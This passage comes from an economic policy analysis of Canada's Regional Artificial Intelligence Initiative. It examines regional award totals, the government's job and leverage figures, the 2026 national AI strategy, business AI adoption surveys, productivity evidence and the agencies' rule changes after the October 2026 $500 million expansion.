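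The table gives a minimum for each region, based on the announcements where they exist and ProposalForge's listings elsewhere. The last column compares this minimum with the region's share of the first $200 million.

| Region | Awards | Amount | Share of first-round money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Ontario | 34 | $37.9 million | 63% |
| Quebec | 63 | $13.5 million | 35% |
| Prairies (Alberta only) | 5 | $6.8 million | 20% |
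| Atlantic Canada | 4 to 40 | $0.4–8.5 million | 3–54% |
| Northern Ontario | 2 | $0.6 million | About 5% |
| Total | 108 to 144 | $59–67 million | 30–34% |

The range for Atlantic Canada is wide because it mixes RAII and REGI money. None of these announcements or listings includes an award in British Columbia, Saskatchewan or the territories, so the true total is certainly higher.

The government reported a count of 218 projects in October 2026. The awards in the table average between $470,000 and $550,000. If the same average held for all 218, the agencies had committed roughly $100 million to $120 million, or 50% to 60% of the first round. British Columbia's high minimum would raise this estimate, and small loans that no minister announced would lower it. If the estimate is about right, the agencies still had $80 million to $100 million of the original money to commit when Solomon announced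 another $500 million.

Agencies pay contributions over the life of a project, which can be three years on the Prairies, so by October companies had probably received much less than the agencies had committed.

### 218 projects

EconoTimes' *Canada Opens Prairie Access to Expanded C$700 Million AI Program* (2026) reports the government's own account of results, which consists of three national figures: 218 projects that have adopted or commercialized AI since 2024, more than 1,100 jobs created or retained, and about $1.77 in other funding attracted for each federal dollar approved.

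The count of projects is the most reliable of the three, because an agency knows how many agreements it has signed. The projects' results so far are less certain. Intelligence Industrielle's agreement runs until June 2027, and at least 81 of the awards only became public between May and July 2026. Many of the 218 projects must still have been under way in October, too early to know whether they would lead to a working system or a product that sells. *Feds Add $500 Million CAD to AI Funding* (Blake, 2026) uses the safer wording, describing them as projects that the program has supported.

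The number of projects also differs from the number of businesses helped. The AI Business Catalyst presumably counts as one project, although it is meant to serve dozens of businesses. With a few more programs like it, the RAII could reach several times more businesses than it has projects, though each business gets much less help from such a program than from a direct contribution.

### More than 1,100 jobs

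The national total comes to about five jobs per project, which is hard to reconcile with the job figures agencies have given for individual announcements. According to CABHI's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Canadian centre for innovation in aging and brain health, CED expected the 63 Quebec projects to help "consolidate" more than 1,700 jobs. PrairiesCan said its five Alberta projects would support more than 70 jobs.

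| | Projects | Jobs | Jobs per project | Federal money per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 218 | More than 1,100 "created or retained" | 5 | $90,000–110,000 (estimate) |
| Quebec, July 2026 | 63 | More than 1,700 "consolidated" | 27 | $7,900 |
| Alberta, May 2026 | 5 | More than 70 "supported" | 14 | $97,000 |

The job count for Quebec's 63 projects is higher than the count for all 218 projects nationwide, and both can be true only if they measure different things. CED may have counted everyone who works at the 63 organizations, reasoning that strengthening an employer makes all its jobs more secure. That would average 27 people per organization, which is normal for small companies. The national figure may cover only jobs that companies linked to their projects, or it may leave out the most recent awards. ACOA's 2023 evaluation warned that the agencies count jobs differently, and the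 gap is large enough that adding or comparing their figures would be a mistake.

The Quebec and Alberta figures are forecasts, since CED "expected" the jobs and PrairiesCan said the funding "will support" them. The national figure is in the past tense, which suggests that companies reported at least some of the jobs after they received money. But neither EconoTimes nor Blake gives a date or method for the national figure, and with so many projects unfinished, it could easily include jobs that companies promised in their applications. It would be wrong to treat the figure as a measured result until the government explains how it got the number.

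Retained jobs are the weakest part of the total. A created job at least corresponds to a person the company hired, although it might have hired that person anyway. A retained job existed before the project, and it belongs in the total only if the company would otherwise have cut it. Suppose a software firm with 20 employees borrows $500,000 and hires two more, creating two jobs. It has also retained 20 jobs if it would have closed without the loan, but none if it would have carried on. The firm has 22 employees either way, so nobody can tell from its payroll how many jobs the loan retained.

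Many of these recipients would also probably have survived without the money, since the selection rules favoured companies with sales, investors or cash of their own. Some start-ups with these advantages still run out of money, but as a group the recipients had better prospects than most.

Even an accurate job count would be an odd way to judge AI adoption, because DMD, like the cannery in the earlier example, could become more productive without hiring anyone. Blake points out more broadly that the government's figures don't necessarily show whether businesses became more productive, profitable or competitive.

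### $1.77 for every federal dollar

The third figure, 1.77, is a leverage ratio, the number of dollars from other sources for each federal dollar approved. At that ratio, the federal share of an average project is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.77), or 36%. A company's $1,385,000 project, for example, would have $500,000 in federal money and $885,000 from other sources.

Much of this follows from the program's rules. Under the 50% cap, businesses have to put in at least $1 for each federal dollar, so their ratio can't be lower than 1, even if they would have invested the same amount without the program.

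Support organizations lower the average. In Quebec and on the Prairies, a non-profit can receive 90% of its costs, so it may need to bring only $0.11 per federal dollar. Non-profits received about a quarter of the money in the southern Ontario and Alberta announcements. If that share held nationally and every non-profit received 90%, businesses would have to bring an average of about $2.32 per federal dollar for the overall ratio to reach 1.77. The federal share of their projects would then be about 30%, far below the limit.

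So the companies seem to be putting in more than the rules require. Federal approval may have reassured other investors and helped companies raise more. It is equally possible that the agencies chose companies that already had the money, or offered less than 50% to stretch their budgets. An agency can raise the ratio by giving less. If it cuts its share of a $1 million project from $500,000 to $250,000 and the company covers the rest, the ratio rises from 1 to 3, although the project is the same.

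The important measure for policy is additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. The table uses the example of the company with the $1,385,000 project and varies only how much it would have spent without that money.

| Spending without the program | Extra spending on the project | Change in the company's and its investors' spending | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
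| Nothing | $1,385,000 | Up $885,000 | 1.77 |
| $885,000, on a smaller project | $500,000 | None | 1.77 |
| $1,385,000, on the same project | None | Down $500,000 | 1.77 |

In the top row, the program actually attracted $885,000. In the bottom row, it attracted nothing and replaced $500,000 that the company would have raised or spent itself. The reported ratio is 1.77 in every row, so the government can't use it to tell which kind of company it has been funding.

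The ratio is probably also a forecast. It uses dollars "approved", and when the agency approves a project it has a budget and evidence of matching funds, not final accounts. A company may spend less than planned if it cuts its project short, or more if it runs over budget.

The regional agencies were funding AI long before the RAII existed. By June 2025, FedDev Ontario had invested more than $415 million in over 110 AI-related projects since 2015, or roughly $40 million a year. Its part of the first RAII round averages $12 million a year. Some of the 218 projects, along with their jobs and matching dollars, might therefore have come about through other programs if the RAII had never started.

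## June 2026: the national AI strategy and the case for funding adoption

Prime Minister Mark Carney released *AI for All* at a Toronto hospital on June 4, 2026, about half a year later than planned. The government had received more than 11,000 public submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. The full text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, covers subjects from privacy law to data centres. Its chapter on AI adoption has one bullet point on the RAII, in which the government promises to "invest $500 million to expand and enhance the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative" but gives no timetable, regional split or new rules.

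Three of the strategy's targets bear on the program:

- Raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034
- Help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031
- Support a 3% increase in GDP, which the government equates with nearly $200 billion

The GDP target is hard to follow. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3% of it is about $100 billion. The government may have added up several years of gains, but it doesn't show the calculation.

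In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Michael Geist (2026) called spending money the easy part and criticized the government for putting off many of the hard policy choices.

### The pledge among the other spending

These are the items for which the strategy promises new money:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund (affordable computing power for smaller firms) | $700 million |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund (growth capital, sometimes in return for shares) | $500 million |
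| RAII | $500 million |
| AI Missions Program, starting with health | $200 million |
| Commercialization programs at the national AI institutes | $130 million |
| Health Sector Data Space | $100 million |
| VITAL, a platform for hospital data | $100 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million |
| Creative Technology Program | $50 million |
| CanCode digital-skills training | $30 million |
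| Total | $2.36 billion |

BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* gives nearly the same total, as did a government spokesperson cited by CKOM. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives a higher total because it includes $500 million for LIFT, a financing program of the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federal bank for entrepreneurs. But BDC launched LIFT on April 24, six weeks before the strategy (BDC, 2026), and the government promises only to "utilize" it, so the lower total is the better measure of new money. iPhone in Canada's total rises to $6.6 billion when it also counts more than $2 billion in existing computing commitments and $1.75 billion announced earlier for venture capital.

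The RAII received 21% of the new money, compared with 8% of the 2024 package. Ottawa had already committed large sums to computing, so the new strategy could spend a larger share on getting businesses to use AI.

LIFT partly overlaps with the RAII. BDC wants to use its $500 million to help more than 1,000 smaller businesses adopt AI. That works out to a little under $500,000 each, which is close to the average RAII award. A manufacturer that wants to finance an AI system may therefore have two federal lenders to choose from.

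The government also expanded the Compute Access Fund before it had used much of the original budget. It announced the first $66 million of the fund's original $300 million on May 12, 2026, for 44 projects, according to its *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*. Three weeks later it promised another $700 million. The RAII probably also had much of its first-round money left, so the government had not seen many finished projects from either program before it decided to pay for more.

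### The government's argument

The case for spending on adoption has four steps:

1. Canada is strong in AI research, and more than 3,500 Canadian companies develop AI.
2. Most other Canadian businesses have been slow to use it.
3. Slow adoption costs the country productivity, meaning output per hour of work.
4. Cost, lack of expertise and uncertainty about where to start hold smaller businesses back, and public money can help with all of these.

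Few people dispute Canada's strength in AI research. In *From Hype to Output*, a commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, Wyonch (2026) notes that Canada produces more AI research per person than the United States or Britain. This matters for commercialization but much less for adoption, since a bakery in Regina can use AI invented anywhere.

Canada's labour productivity growth has also slowed. Wyonch puts it at an average of about 3% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and 1% from 2000 to 2019. Productivity then fell from mid-2020 to mid-2023 and has since grown by less than 1% a year.

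The government cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts", so it expects much of the benefit without the new spending. The case for the RAII therefore depends on what the program can add to adoption that is already under way.

### Why a business might need a subsidy

A business has good reason to buy an AI system that will pay for itself, even without help. To justify funding adoption, the government therefore needs to explain why businesses would invest too little on their own. ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, which followed the G7 summit that Canada hosted in June 2025, offers several explanations.

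One reason to fund adoption is that smaller businesses have less access to bank loans and venture capital. A bank can repossess a truck, but a half-finished AI system trained on one company's data is worth little to anyone else, so the bank may refuse a project that would have paid off. According to Insurance Business' *Canadian insurers lead on AI uptake as overall business adoption lags*, a third of Canadian businesses cite access to finance as a barrier to adopting new technology. The RAII's loans address this problem well, especially where the agency asks for no collateral. But the businesses with the worst access to finance are also the least likely to meet PrairiesCan's matching-funds requirement.

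Returns are also uncertain. Many smaller businesses struggle to identify a use for AI or estimate what it would earn, and they stop after a pilot. An interest-free loan does little to help, because a surviving company still owes the full amount if its AI system fails. A grant would cover part of the loss. A visit to a similar plant where the system already works might reduce the uncertainty for far less money.

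Fixed costs are a weaker reason to fund adoption. As the blueprint notes, a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of an AI system, but that may mean the system isn't worth buying at that scale. A service whose cost is shared by 50 firms would make more sense than 50 separate loans.

The remaining reason is the standard economic one for subsidizing innovation, which is that other firms get some of the benefits. Suppose a camera system costs a cannery $500,000 and saves it $450,000 over the system's lifetime, in today's money. Other canneries learn from the project and save $150,000. The system is worth $600,000 to the economy, but the cannery would lose $50,000 on it, so it doesn't buy it. An interest-free loan for half the cost, with the 29% grant equivalent calculated earlier, is worth about $72,000 to the cannery, enough to change its decision. If the system would have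 saved the cannery $550,000, the cannery would have bought it anyway, and the loan would only add to its profit.

How much other firms learn depends on what the first one shares. The hope in the blueprint is that early adopters will pass on their lessons and help bring tailored products to market. But a cannery that has spent months labelling photographs of damaged tins has little reason to give them to competitors. Wyonch cites Corrado and colleagues (2025), who found that the growing importance of proprietary data slows the spread of innovation, and that so far this outweighs the efficiency gains from the data. This is a good reason to make funded companies demonstrate their systems to others.

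### How many businesses use AI

The best Canadian evidence on adoption is a survey in which Statistics Canada asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the past 12 months. The agency's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is based on a random sample of 21,105 establishments with employees, stratified by region, industry and size. Of these, 9,251 (44%) answered between April 1 and May 6, 2026. Businesses that didn't answer may also be slower to adopt new technology, but a random sample of this size is much better evidence than most surveys about AI.

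The table shows the share of businesses that reported using AI each spring. The 2024 figures by industry come from an earlier Statistics Canada release.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 6.1% | 12.2% | 19.2% |
| Information and cultural industries | 20.9% | 35.6% | 42.3% |
| Finance and insurance | 10.9% | 31.7% | 40.4% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 13.7% | 30.6% | 32.4% |
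| Urban businesses | 6.7% | 13.3% | 21.0% |
| Rural businesses | 3.3% | 5.7% | 9.9% |

The national rate tripled in two years. The strategy's "12 percent today" was a year old, and the newer survey had closed four weeks before Carney spoke. The increase exceeded expectations. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), the source of another figure in the strategy, 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI within a year. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce projected 17% to 18% for 2026, according to the Medicine Hat and District Chamber of Commerce's *The Big Questions about AI and Canadian Business*. Adoption rose by 7.0 percentage points, more than the year before, although Wyonch had inferred from businesses' modest plans that it was slowing.

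The lowest rates in 2026 were in construction (9.2%), wholesale trade (7.9%) and the group of industries that includes farming and fishing (4.5%). Rural adoption has tripled too, but the gap between urban and rural businesses has grown from 3.4 to 11.1 percentage points. Wyonch found above-average use in Ontario, Quebec and Manitoba in 2025.

By size, businesses with 100 or more employees lead at 27.8%, but those with one to four employees, at 19.9%, are also slightly above the national average of 19.2%. Businesses with 5 to 99 employees must therefore average less than 19.2%. FedDev Ontario's first-round adoption stream was largely for these firms, since it required at least five employees. Adopting AI is harder for a machine shop with 40 workers, which has to fit it into equipment and routines that many people depend on, than for a two-person consultancy that can start using a chatbot in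 an afternoon.

Statistics Canada counts both as users if AI had a part in their products or services, so its survey is a poor measure of how deeply businesses use AI. Among businesses that use AI, 36.6% use it for data analytics and 28.2% for chatbots or virtual agents, but only 4.6%, or about 0.9% of all businesses, use machine or computer vision. Less than 3% of all businesses use the broader category of image or pattern recognition, so a custom inspection system like the cannery's remains rare in Canada.

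Other surveys give very different rates because they count different things. *AI Adoption and Workforce Training Investment in Canada* (2026), by the small-business association CFIB, reports that nearly 45% of businesses use generative AI in their operations. BDC's figures for smaller businesses are 30% for 2025 and, as cited in *Bridging the AI Gap in Canadian SMEs*, 66% for 2024. Presumably BDC changed the question, since half of the users are unlikely to have stopped using AI within a year. The evidence that adoption is rising is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. A survey for the federal Privacy Commissioner found a rise from 6% to 16% in 2025, according to the Western Standard.

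Workers are ahead of their employers in adopting AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* cites a Statistics Canada finding that 35.9% of workers used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026. Some of them work for businesses that would truthfully answer "no" on the business survey.

Progress toward the 60% target will soon be harder to track. Wyonch reports that Statistics Canada planned the last release of this survey for August 2026. The agency will publish new figures from a program called TechStat starting in 2027, but if it words the question differently, those figures will not be directly comparable with the government's 12% starting point.

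### Canada and other countries

The blueprint has national adoption rates for the G7, and the OECD (2026) has an average for its member countries with available data.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | – | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| France | 5.9% | 9.9% | – |
| Germany | 11.6% | 19.8% | – |
| Italy | 5.1% | 8.2% | – |
| Japan | 16.9% | 18.4% | – |
| United Kingdom | 9.9% | 16.1% | 20.5% |
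| United States | 4.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| OECD average | 8.7% | 14.2% | 20.2% |

Canada's 19.2% in the spring of 2026 is close to the British and OECD rates for 2025, which suggests a lag of around a year. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are much further ahead, each above 35%. But the United States is below Canada in the table, although Wyonch ranks it first in the G7 for intensive use of AI in core business functions, with Canada second. National agencies ask different questions of different firms, so a gap of a few points between two countries doesn't mean much.

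The strategy says only about 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France. But the government's own blueprint puts the rate at about 12.5% for smaller Canadian companies. Wyonch notes that the latest internationally comparable Canadian data are from 2023. The 8% may come from that data, in which case the government compared an old Canadian figure with newer foreign ones.

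Canada's clearest shortfall is among larger firms. The OECD reports that 52.0% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 27.8% of Canadian businesses with 100 or more employees in 2026. The OECD usually defines a large firm as one with at least 250 employees, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. The OECD rate for small firms was 17.4%, and Canada's smallest businesses were above that by 2026. Because of its usual size limit, the RAII can reach only some of the firms where Canada seems furthest behind.

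Some evidence suggests that Canadian firms also use AI less deeply than firms elsewhere. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports on a survey of executives at large and growing software companies that sell to other businesses. In Canada, 44% said their companies had adopted agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 67% across the United States, Britain and Israel. Shallow use is common everywhere, though. According to Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report*, an OECD survey of smaller firms classed 76% of AI users as "novices" who use basic tools for isolated tasks, even though the sample leaned toward digitally advanced firms.

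### Whether adoption raises productivity

BDC promoted LIFT with the finding that smaller businesses using AI were 24% more productive than those that weren't. A gap like that can exist even if AI doesn't raise productivity, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology first.

Jiang Li of ISED and Huju Liu of Statistics Canada tested this with Canadian data, as summarized in Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026). They linked the 2019 and 2021 waves of a technology survey to administrative records and compared output per worker at firms with and without AI, then made the comparison stricter in two stages.

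| What the comparison takes into account | Productivity advantage of AI users |
|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital, ownership and trade | 16.8% |
| The above, plus productivity before adopting AI | 10.2% |
| All of the above, plus research, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and technology training | 5.1%, not statistically significant |

More than a third of the original productivity advantage disappeared once Li and Liu accounted for adopters being more productive to begin with. Half of the rest disappeared when they compared firms with similar technology and training. The remaining 5.1% advantage could be a modest real effect or chance. Li and Liu also found no significant link between adoption and short-term productivity growth.

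This is the most relevant study for the RAII, and one of its authors works for the department behind the strategy. However, its data predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the systems that businesses use in 2026. Its strictest comparison may also understate AI's benefit. If a firm starts using data analytics because it wants AI, some of the benefit that Li and Liu attribute to analytics belongs to AI.

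Studies of generative AI are more encouraging. Wyonch cites a review by Coupe and Wu (2025), which found that these tools raised labour productivity by an average of 17% in particular tasks or departments. The effect on a whole company is smaller. If workers spend a fifth of their time on tasks that AI speeds up by 17%, the company's productivity rises by about 3%.

Gains may also take years to appear. When companies adopt a technology like AI, their measured productivity usually falls before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A cannery, for example, first has to pay people to label photographs, retrain staff and rearrange the line, so for months its costs are higher but its output is not. Wyonch expects the large gains to be a decade or more away, after companies have reorganized their work around AI. That estimate relies on the history of older technologies, and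 Hall (2026), in *AI in Canada*, an analysis for TD Economics, notes that generative AI is spreading faster than they did. But Hall also argues that lasting gains need investment in data, skills and reorganization, and Canada has been weak in such investment.

Firms that already have these things are the most likely to adopt AI. Li and Liu found that firms using data analytics were 15.0 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that didn't, while spending on research added only 2.0 points. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that advanced technologies tend to build on simpler ones across 15 OECD countries. For a furniture maker that keeps its orders on paper, the most useful part of an RAII project might be the money for collecting and cleaning data.

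### How much of the gap is left for the program

Canada has a little over a million businesses with employees, so a rise from 6.1% to 19.2% means roughly 140,000 more of them use AI. Even if each of the 218 RAII projects had turned one business into a new user, they would account for less than 0.2% of the increase.

The government may not need to speed up adoption to meet its target. Going from 19.2% in 2026 to 60% in 2034 requires an average increase of 5.1 percentage points a year, and the last two yearly increases were 6.1 and 7.0 points. Growth will probably slow eventually, since 40.0% of businesses told Statistics Canada in 2026 that AI was not relevant to them. The remaining 60% only just matches the target, so nearly all of those businesses would have to adopt AI unless the government could persuade some of the others that it is relevant.

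The program's budget is much too small to do this directly. The AI Business Catalyst in Toronto costs $32,000 per business. At that price, the new $500 million would reach about 15,600 businesses, or 1.4% of the total. The national adoption rate has recently risen by that much in two or three months. At the program's average award of around $500,000, the money would pay for about 1,000 projects.

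Most businesses that don't use AI may also need something other than money. According to the strategy, 78% of them don't see how AI would benefit their goods or services, which the government calls "a translation problem". Lawrence Zhang, in ITIF's *Canada’s AI Strategy Rightly Targets Adoption, but Funding Alone Won’t Get Results* (2026), argues that cheaper financing won't persuade these businesses and that they need to see AI working in operations like their own, through test sites and advisory services. The survey evidence mostly supports Zhang, since only 10.6% of businesses named cost as a barrier in 2026.

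Some doubters are changing their minds without a subsidy. Wyonch's figures for the summer of 2025 imply that about 52% of all businesses had no plans to use AI because they saw no use for it. A year later, the share was about 42%, based on figures in Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat*. Other doubters may be right that AI has little to offer them.

The translation problem gives the government a reason to fund companies that sell AI, as the RAII has mostly done. A wholesaler that sees no use for a general chatbot might see the use of a product built for wholesalers, and one such product can reach hundreds of firms. This would help adoption only if the agencies favoured AI companies with customers in the Canadian industries that lag in using AI.

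The best argument for funding adopters directly is that it could deepen adoption. Chatbots are spreading without federal help, but systems built into production lines are still rare, and building them is risky. Wyonch cites a 2025 study by Challapally and colleagues in which 60% of companies had evaluated custom or enterprise AI systems but only 5% had put one into production. The tools that succeeded needed little setup, while those that needed extensive customization often stalled. CED's rule against off-the-shelf software therefore steers its money toward the kind of project that fails most often. Funding these projects can be sensible because private lenders avoid them, but the agencies should expect many to fail.

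Mid-sized businesses are probably the best match for the loans. Among businesses with 20 to 99 employees, 15.1% name cost as a barrier, compared with 9.8% of those with 5 to 19. They are large enough to need a custom system and pay half its cost, and fewer of them (34.3%) consider AI irrelevant.

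## October 2026: what the extra $500 million changes

Evan Solomon announced the $500 million in Ottawa on October 13, 2026, and invited businesses to apply immediately. The government will spend it over five years through the same seven agencies. According to FedDev Ontario, the support will focus on health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics, though each agency can add its region's other strengths.

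This was the $500 million that the government had promised in June. Cole (2026) described it as delivery on that pledge in *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up*. The $700 million total fits this account, since it equals the first $200 million plus one addition of $500 million. Two additions would make $1.2 billion. Eleanor Olszewski, the minister responsible for PrairiesCan, referred to the same money in Edmonton on October 22, when she announced the expansion in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba.

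The ministers gave somewhat different reasons for the spending. Solomon wanted the technology, talent and economic value to stay "anchored in Canada and under Canadian control". Mélanie Joly, speaking for Quebec, wanted smaller businesses to build AI into their operations and AI companies to reach new markets. Olszewski expected Prairie businesses to become more productive, competitive and resilient, according to PrairiesCan's *Government of Canada expands support for artificial intelligence adoption and commercialization* (2026).

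The program's rules do little to protect Canadian control. Applicants on the Prairies must be incorporated to do business in Canada and have staffed facilities in the region, but the eligibility list in PrairiesCan's *Who can apply* has no ownership condition. An interest-free loan also gives the government no shares it could use to resist a foreign takeover. PrairiesCan may prefer adoption projects that use Canadian AI, but a manufacturer in Saskatoon can still choose an American system. PacifiCan gives priority to projects that use Canadian AI or strengthen Canada's AI capabilities.

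### How much money per year

The first round averages $40 million a year and runs until March 2029. PrairiesCan's new end date for projects, March 31, 2031, suggests that the added $500 million covers the fiscal years 2026–27 to 2030–31, an average of $100 million a year. If the agencies spent both sums evenly, the program would have $140 million a year for three years and then $100 million a year for two.

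Actual spending will almost certainly be spread less evenly across the years. Half of the first fiscal year had passed before applications opened, and the agencies pay out money only as projects proceed. PrairiesCan reimburses companies for a share of the bills they have already paid, and companies can submit claims up to four times a year. A company that spends $600,000 in one quarter of a half-funded project must therefore pay the full amount first and gets $300,000 back some weeks later. The first round also started slowly, at least in Northern Ontario, where FedNor's yearly RAII budget more than doubled between the first year and the second. Spending in 2026–27 will probably be well below $140 million, with more in the later years.

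### A third purpose

In its first two years, the program had two official purposes, commercialization and adoption. PrairiesCan's *Help guide for the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) expression of interest* still listed only those two on October 9, four days before the announcement. ISED now lists a third, "ecosystem enablement", which is the support for intermediaries.

The agencies already funded such organizations. Cole reports that PrairiesCan had funded Co.Labs, a Saskatchewan incubator, and PacifiCan had funded British Columbia's provincial health authority. On the Prairies, the old rules placed advisory services and test sites under adoption, and help for start-ups under commercialization. The new category mostly gives existing work its own heading, although PrairiesCan's *Program information* adds introducing young Canadians to careers in AI, which the old rules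 did not include.

Even so, a separate heading could shift money toward non-profits, which would make the program more expensive because non-profits usually don't repay. The agencies seem to be starting with businesses. PacifiCan limited its first intake to them, ACOA's current call is for businesses only, and CED normally considers non-profits by invitation.

### The new list of sectors

Before October, PrairiesCan gave agriculture, clean technology, health care and manufacturing as examples of critical sectors for AI adoption. The national list now also includes energy and natural resources, transportation, and robotics, but no longer includes clean technology by name.

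Agriculture belongs on a list meant to raise AI adoption, since farming and fishing are in the industry group with the lowest AI use in Statistics Canada's 2026 survey. But wholesale trade and construction, the two industries with the next lowest use, are not on it. The government chose the sectors for Canada's "strong expertise and economic potential" rather than for low AI use.

The list of priorities may not affect many decisions, because officials can find one that fits most reasonable proposals. On the Prairies, a project has to fit one of eight priority areas, which are almost unchanged. One of them, digital industries, covers nearly any company that sells AI software. PacifiCan adds seven sectors of its own to the five national ones, plus exports, major projects, and adoption among Indigenous peoples and youth.

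In Quebec the list conflicts with another rule. CED may give priority to adoption projects in transportation, but it won't fund businesses that provide transportation services. A company that makes bus parts could presumably apply, while a trucking company that wants AI to plan its routes could not.

### Later deadlines and looser rules on the Prairies

PrairiesCan changed more than its dates:

| | Before the expansion | Current rules |
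|---|---|---|
| Last day to apply | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2029 |
| Projects must end by | March 31, 2029 | March 31, 2031 |
| Minimum time in business | 2 years | 1 year |
| Annual financial statements for the first stage | Past 2 years | Past year |
| Research excluded from funding | Readiness levels 1–6 | Readiness levels 1–5 |
| Limit on all government money for a business project | 50% of costs | 50% of capital costs, 75% of other costs |

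The current dates come from PrairiesCan and the requirement for financial statements from PrairiesCan's *Apply*.

The old dates were hardly workable for late applicants. PrairiesCan takes up to 30 days to respond to an expression of interest and about 90 business days to decide on a full application. A company that applied on the last day in 2028 would have heard around June 2029, more than two months after all projects had to be finished. A company that applies on the last day in 2029 should hear by about June 2030, leaving about nine months for the work. A full three-year project still has to start by the spring of 2028.

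The technology readiness threshold for commercialization projects also appears to have dropped from level 7 to level 6. PrairiesCan used to require projects "at above" level 7 and now requires them "at above" level 6, which read literally would mean minimums of 8 and 7. But the agency's own guide gave the old range as levels 7 to 9, and the list of excluded research now stops at level 5. A start-up in Winnipeg can therefore probably now apply with a prototype that works under realistic conditions, as one in Toronto could in 2024. A company at exactly level 6 may want to check with the agency before spending weeks on the application.

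The change with the most money at stake is probably the limit on government funding. PrairiesCan still lends at most half of a project's cost, but under the August guide the other half had to come from non-government sources. For a $1 million project made up entirely of wages and consultants' fees, a company used to need $500,000 of private money. Now it could borrow $500,000 from PrairiesCan, get $250,000 from its province, and put in $250,000 of private money.

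This helps companies with good projects but little cash, which the old rule tended to exclude. It also means private investors may have less at stake. The phrase "other funding" suggests that the government's leverage ratio counts provincial money. If it does, the project in the example has a ratio of 1 under either rule, even though the private contribution is half as large under the new one.

PrairiesCan does not seem to have fully updated its terms. On the same page where it sets the 75% limit, it also warns that it may reduce a contribution to keep government assistance, including research tax credits, at 50%. The two rules are hard to reconcile for a project with few capital costs.

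### British Columbia opens the program to adopters

PacifiCan made the largest change to who can apply. Its earlier rules allowed businesses to propose adoption projects only "in exceptional cases". A sawmill in Prince George that wanted to use AI, for example, normally had to seek help from a non-profit. Adoption is now one of two regular routes for businesses under PacifiCan's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative in British Columbia*.

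The agency also reduced its minimum loan from $500,000 to $200,000 and raised the maximum from $3 million to $5 million. Since it lends up to half of a project's cost, the smallest eligible project now costs $400,000 instead of $1 million. PacifiCan's first-round budget of $32.2 million would have covered 161 loans at the new minimum, compared with 64 at the old one.

A business adopting AI needs 5 to 500 full-time employees and three years of operation in the province, while a company commercializing AI needs only one employee and one year. FedDev Ontario used the same limits in 2024. PrairiesCan's new one-year rule for AI companies matches FedDev Ontario's, so the agencies' eligibility rules are becoming more alike.

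Businesses had little time to apply under the new rules. The intake closed at noon on November 23, 41 days after Solomon's announcement and 18 days after PacifiCan's online information session. It covered funding starting in the 2026–27 fiscal year, which ends on March 31. The agency therefore had about four months to choose projects and get them started, a schedule that suits companies with a plan ready. PacifiCan has promised further intakes for both businesses and non-profits, for investments that start after April 1, 2027.

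### Where each agency stands

The Atlantic entry in the table comes from ACOA's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative in Atlantic Canada*, the Northern Ontario entry from FedNor's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) for Northern Ontario*, and the Quebec entry from CED. The southern Ontario entry comes from helloDarwin's *FedDev — Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, a commercial listing of the adoption stream.

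| Agency | Applications, early December 2026 | Federal money per project | Maximum share of costs | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACOA | Open call for businesses, no closing date given | At least $1 million | Not stated | Routine software, standard business-management systems, training-only projects |
| CED | Open, no deadline given | No limits given | 50% for businesses, 90% for non-profits | Off-the-shelf software, training-only projects, retailers, restaurants, municipalities, public health bodies |
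| FedDev Ontario | Adoption stream open until January 19, 2027 | Up to $5 million | 50% for businesses | Land, vehicles, inventory, operating costs |
| FedNor | Open, no deadline given | The minimum the project needs | 50% for businesses, 90% for non-profits | Retail and service businesses, basic research, routine subscriptions |
| PrairiesCan | Open until December 31, 2029 | $250,000 to $5 million | 50% for businesses, 90% for non-profits | Early research, ongoing operating costs |
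| PacifiCan | First business intake ended November 23 | $200,000 to $5 million | 50% for businesses | Adopters with fewer than 5 employees |
| CanNor | Taking applications in July, before the expansion | No limits given | Not stated | None listed |

The January 19 deadline for southern Ontario needs checking with FedDev Ontario, because helloDarwin's listing still includes instructions from the 2024 round. If the date is right, businesses there have 98 days to apply, compared with 59 in the first round.

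Quebec has the longest list of exclusions. Besides its limits on software and training projects, CED excludes general IT upgrades and businesses such as hair salons, daycares, bars and housing builders. Many of these businesses serve only local customers, so subsidizing one may mainly help it take sales from a nearby competitor. Subsidizing a steel plant that sells abroad is less likely to have that effect.

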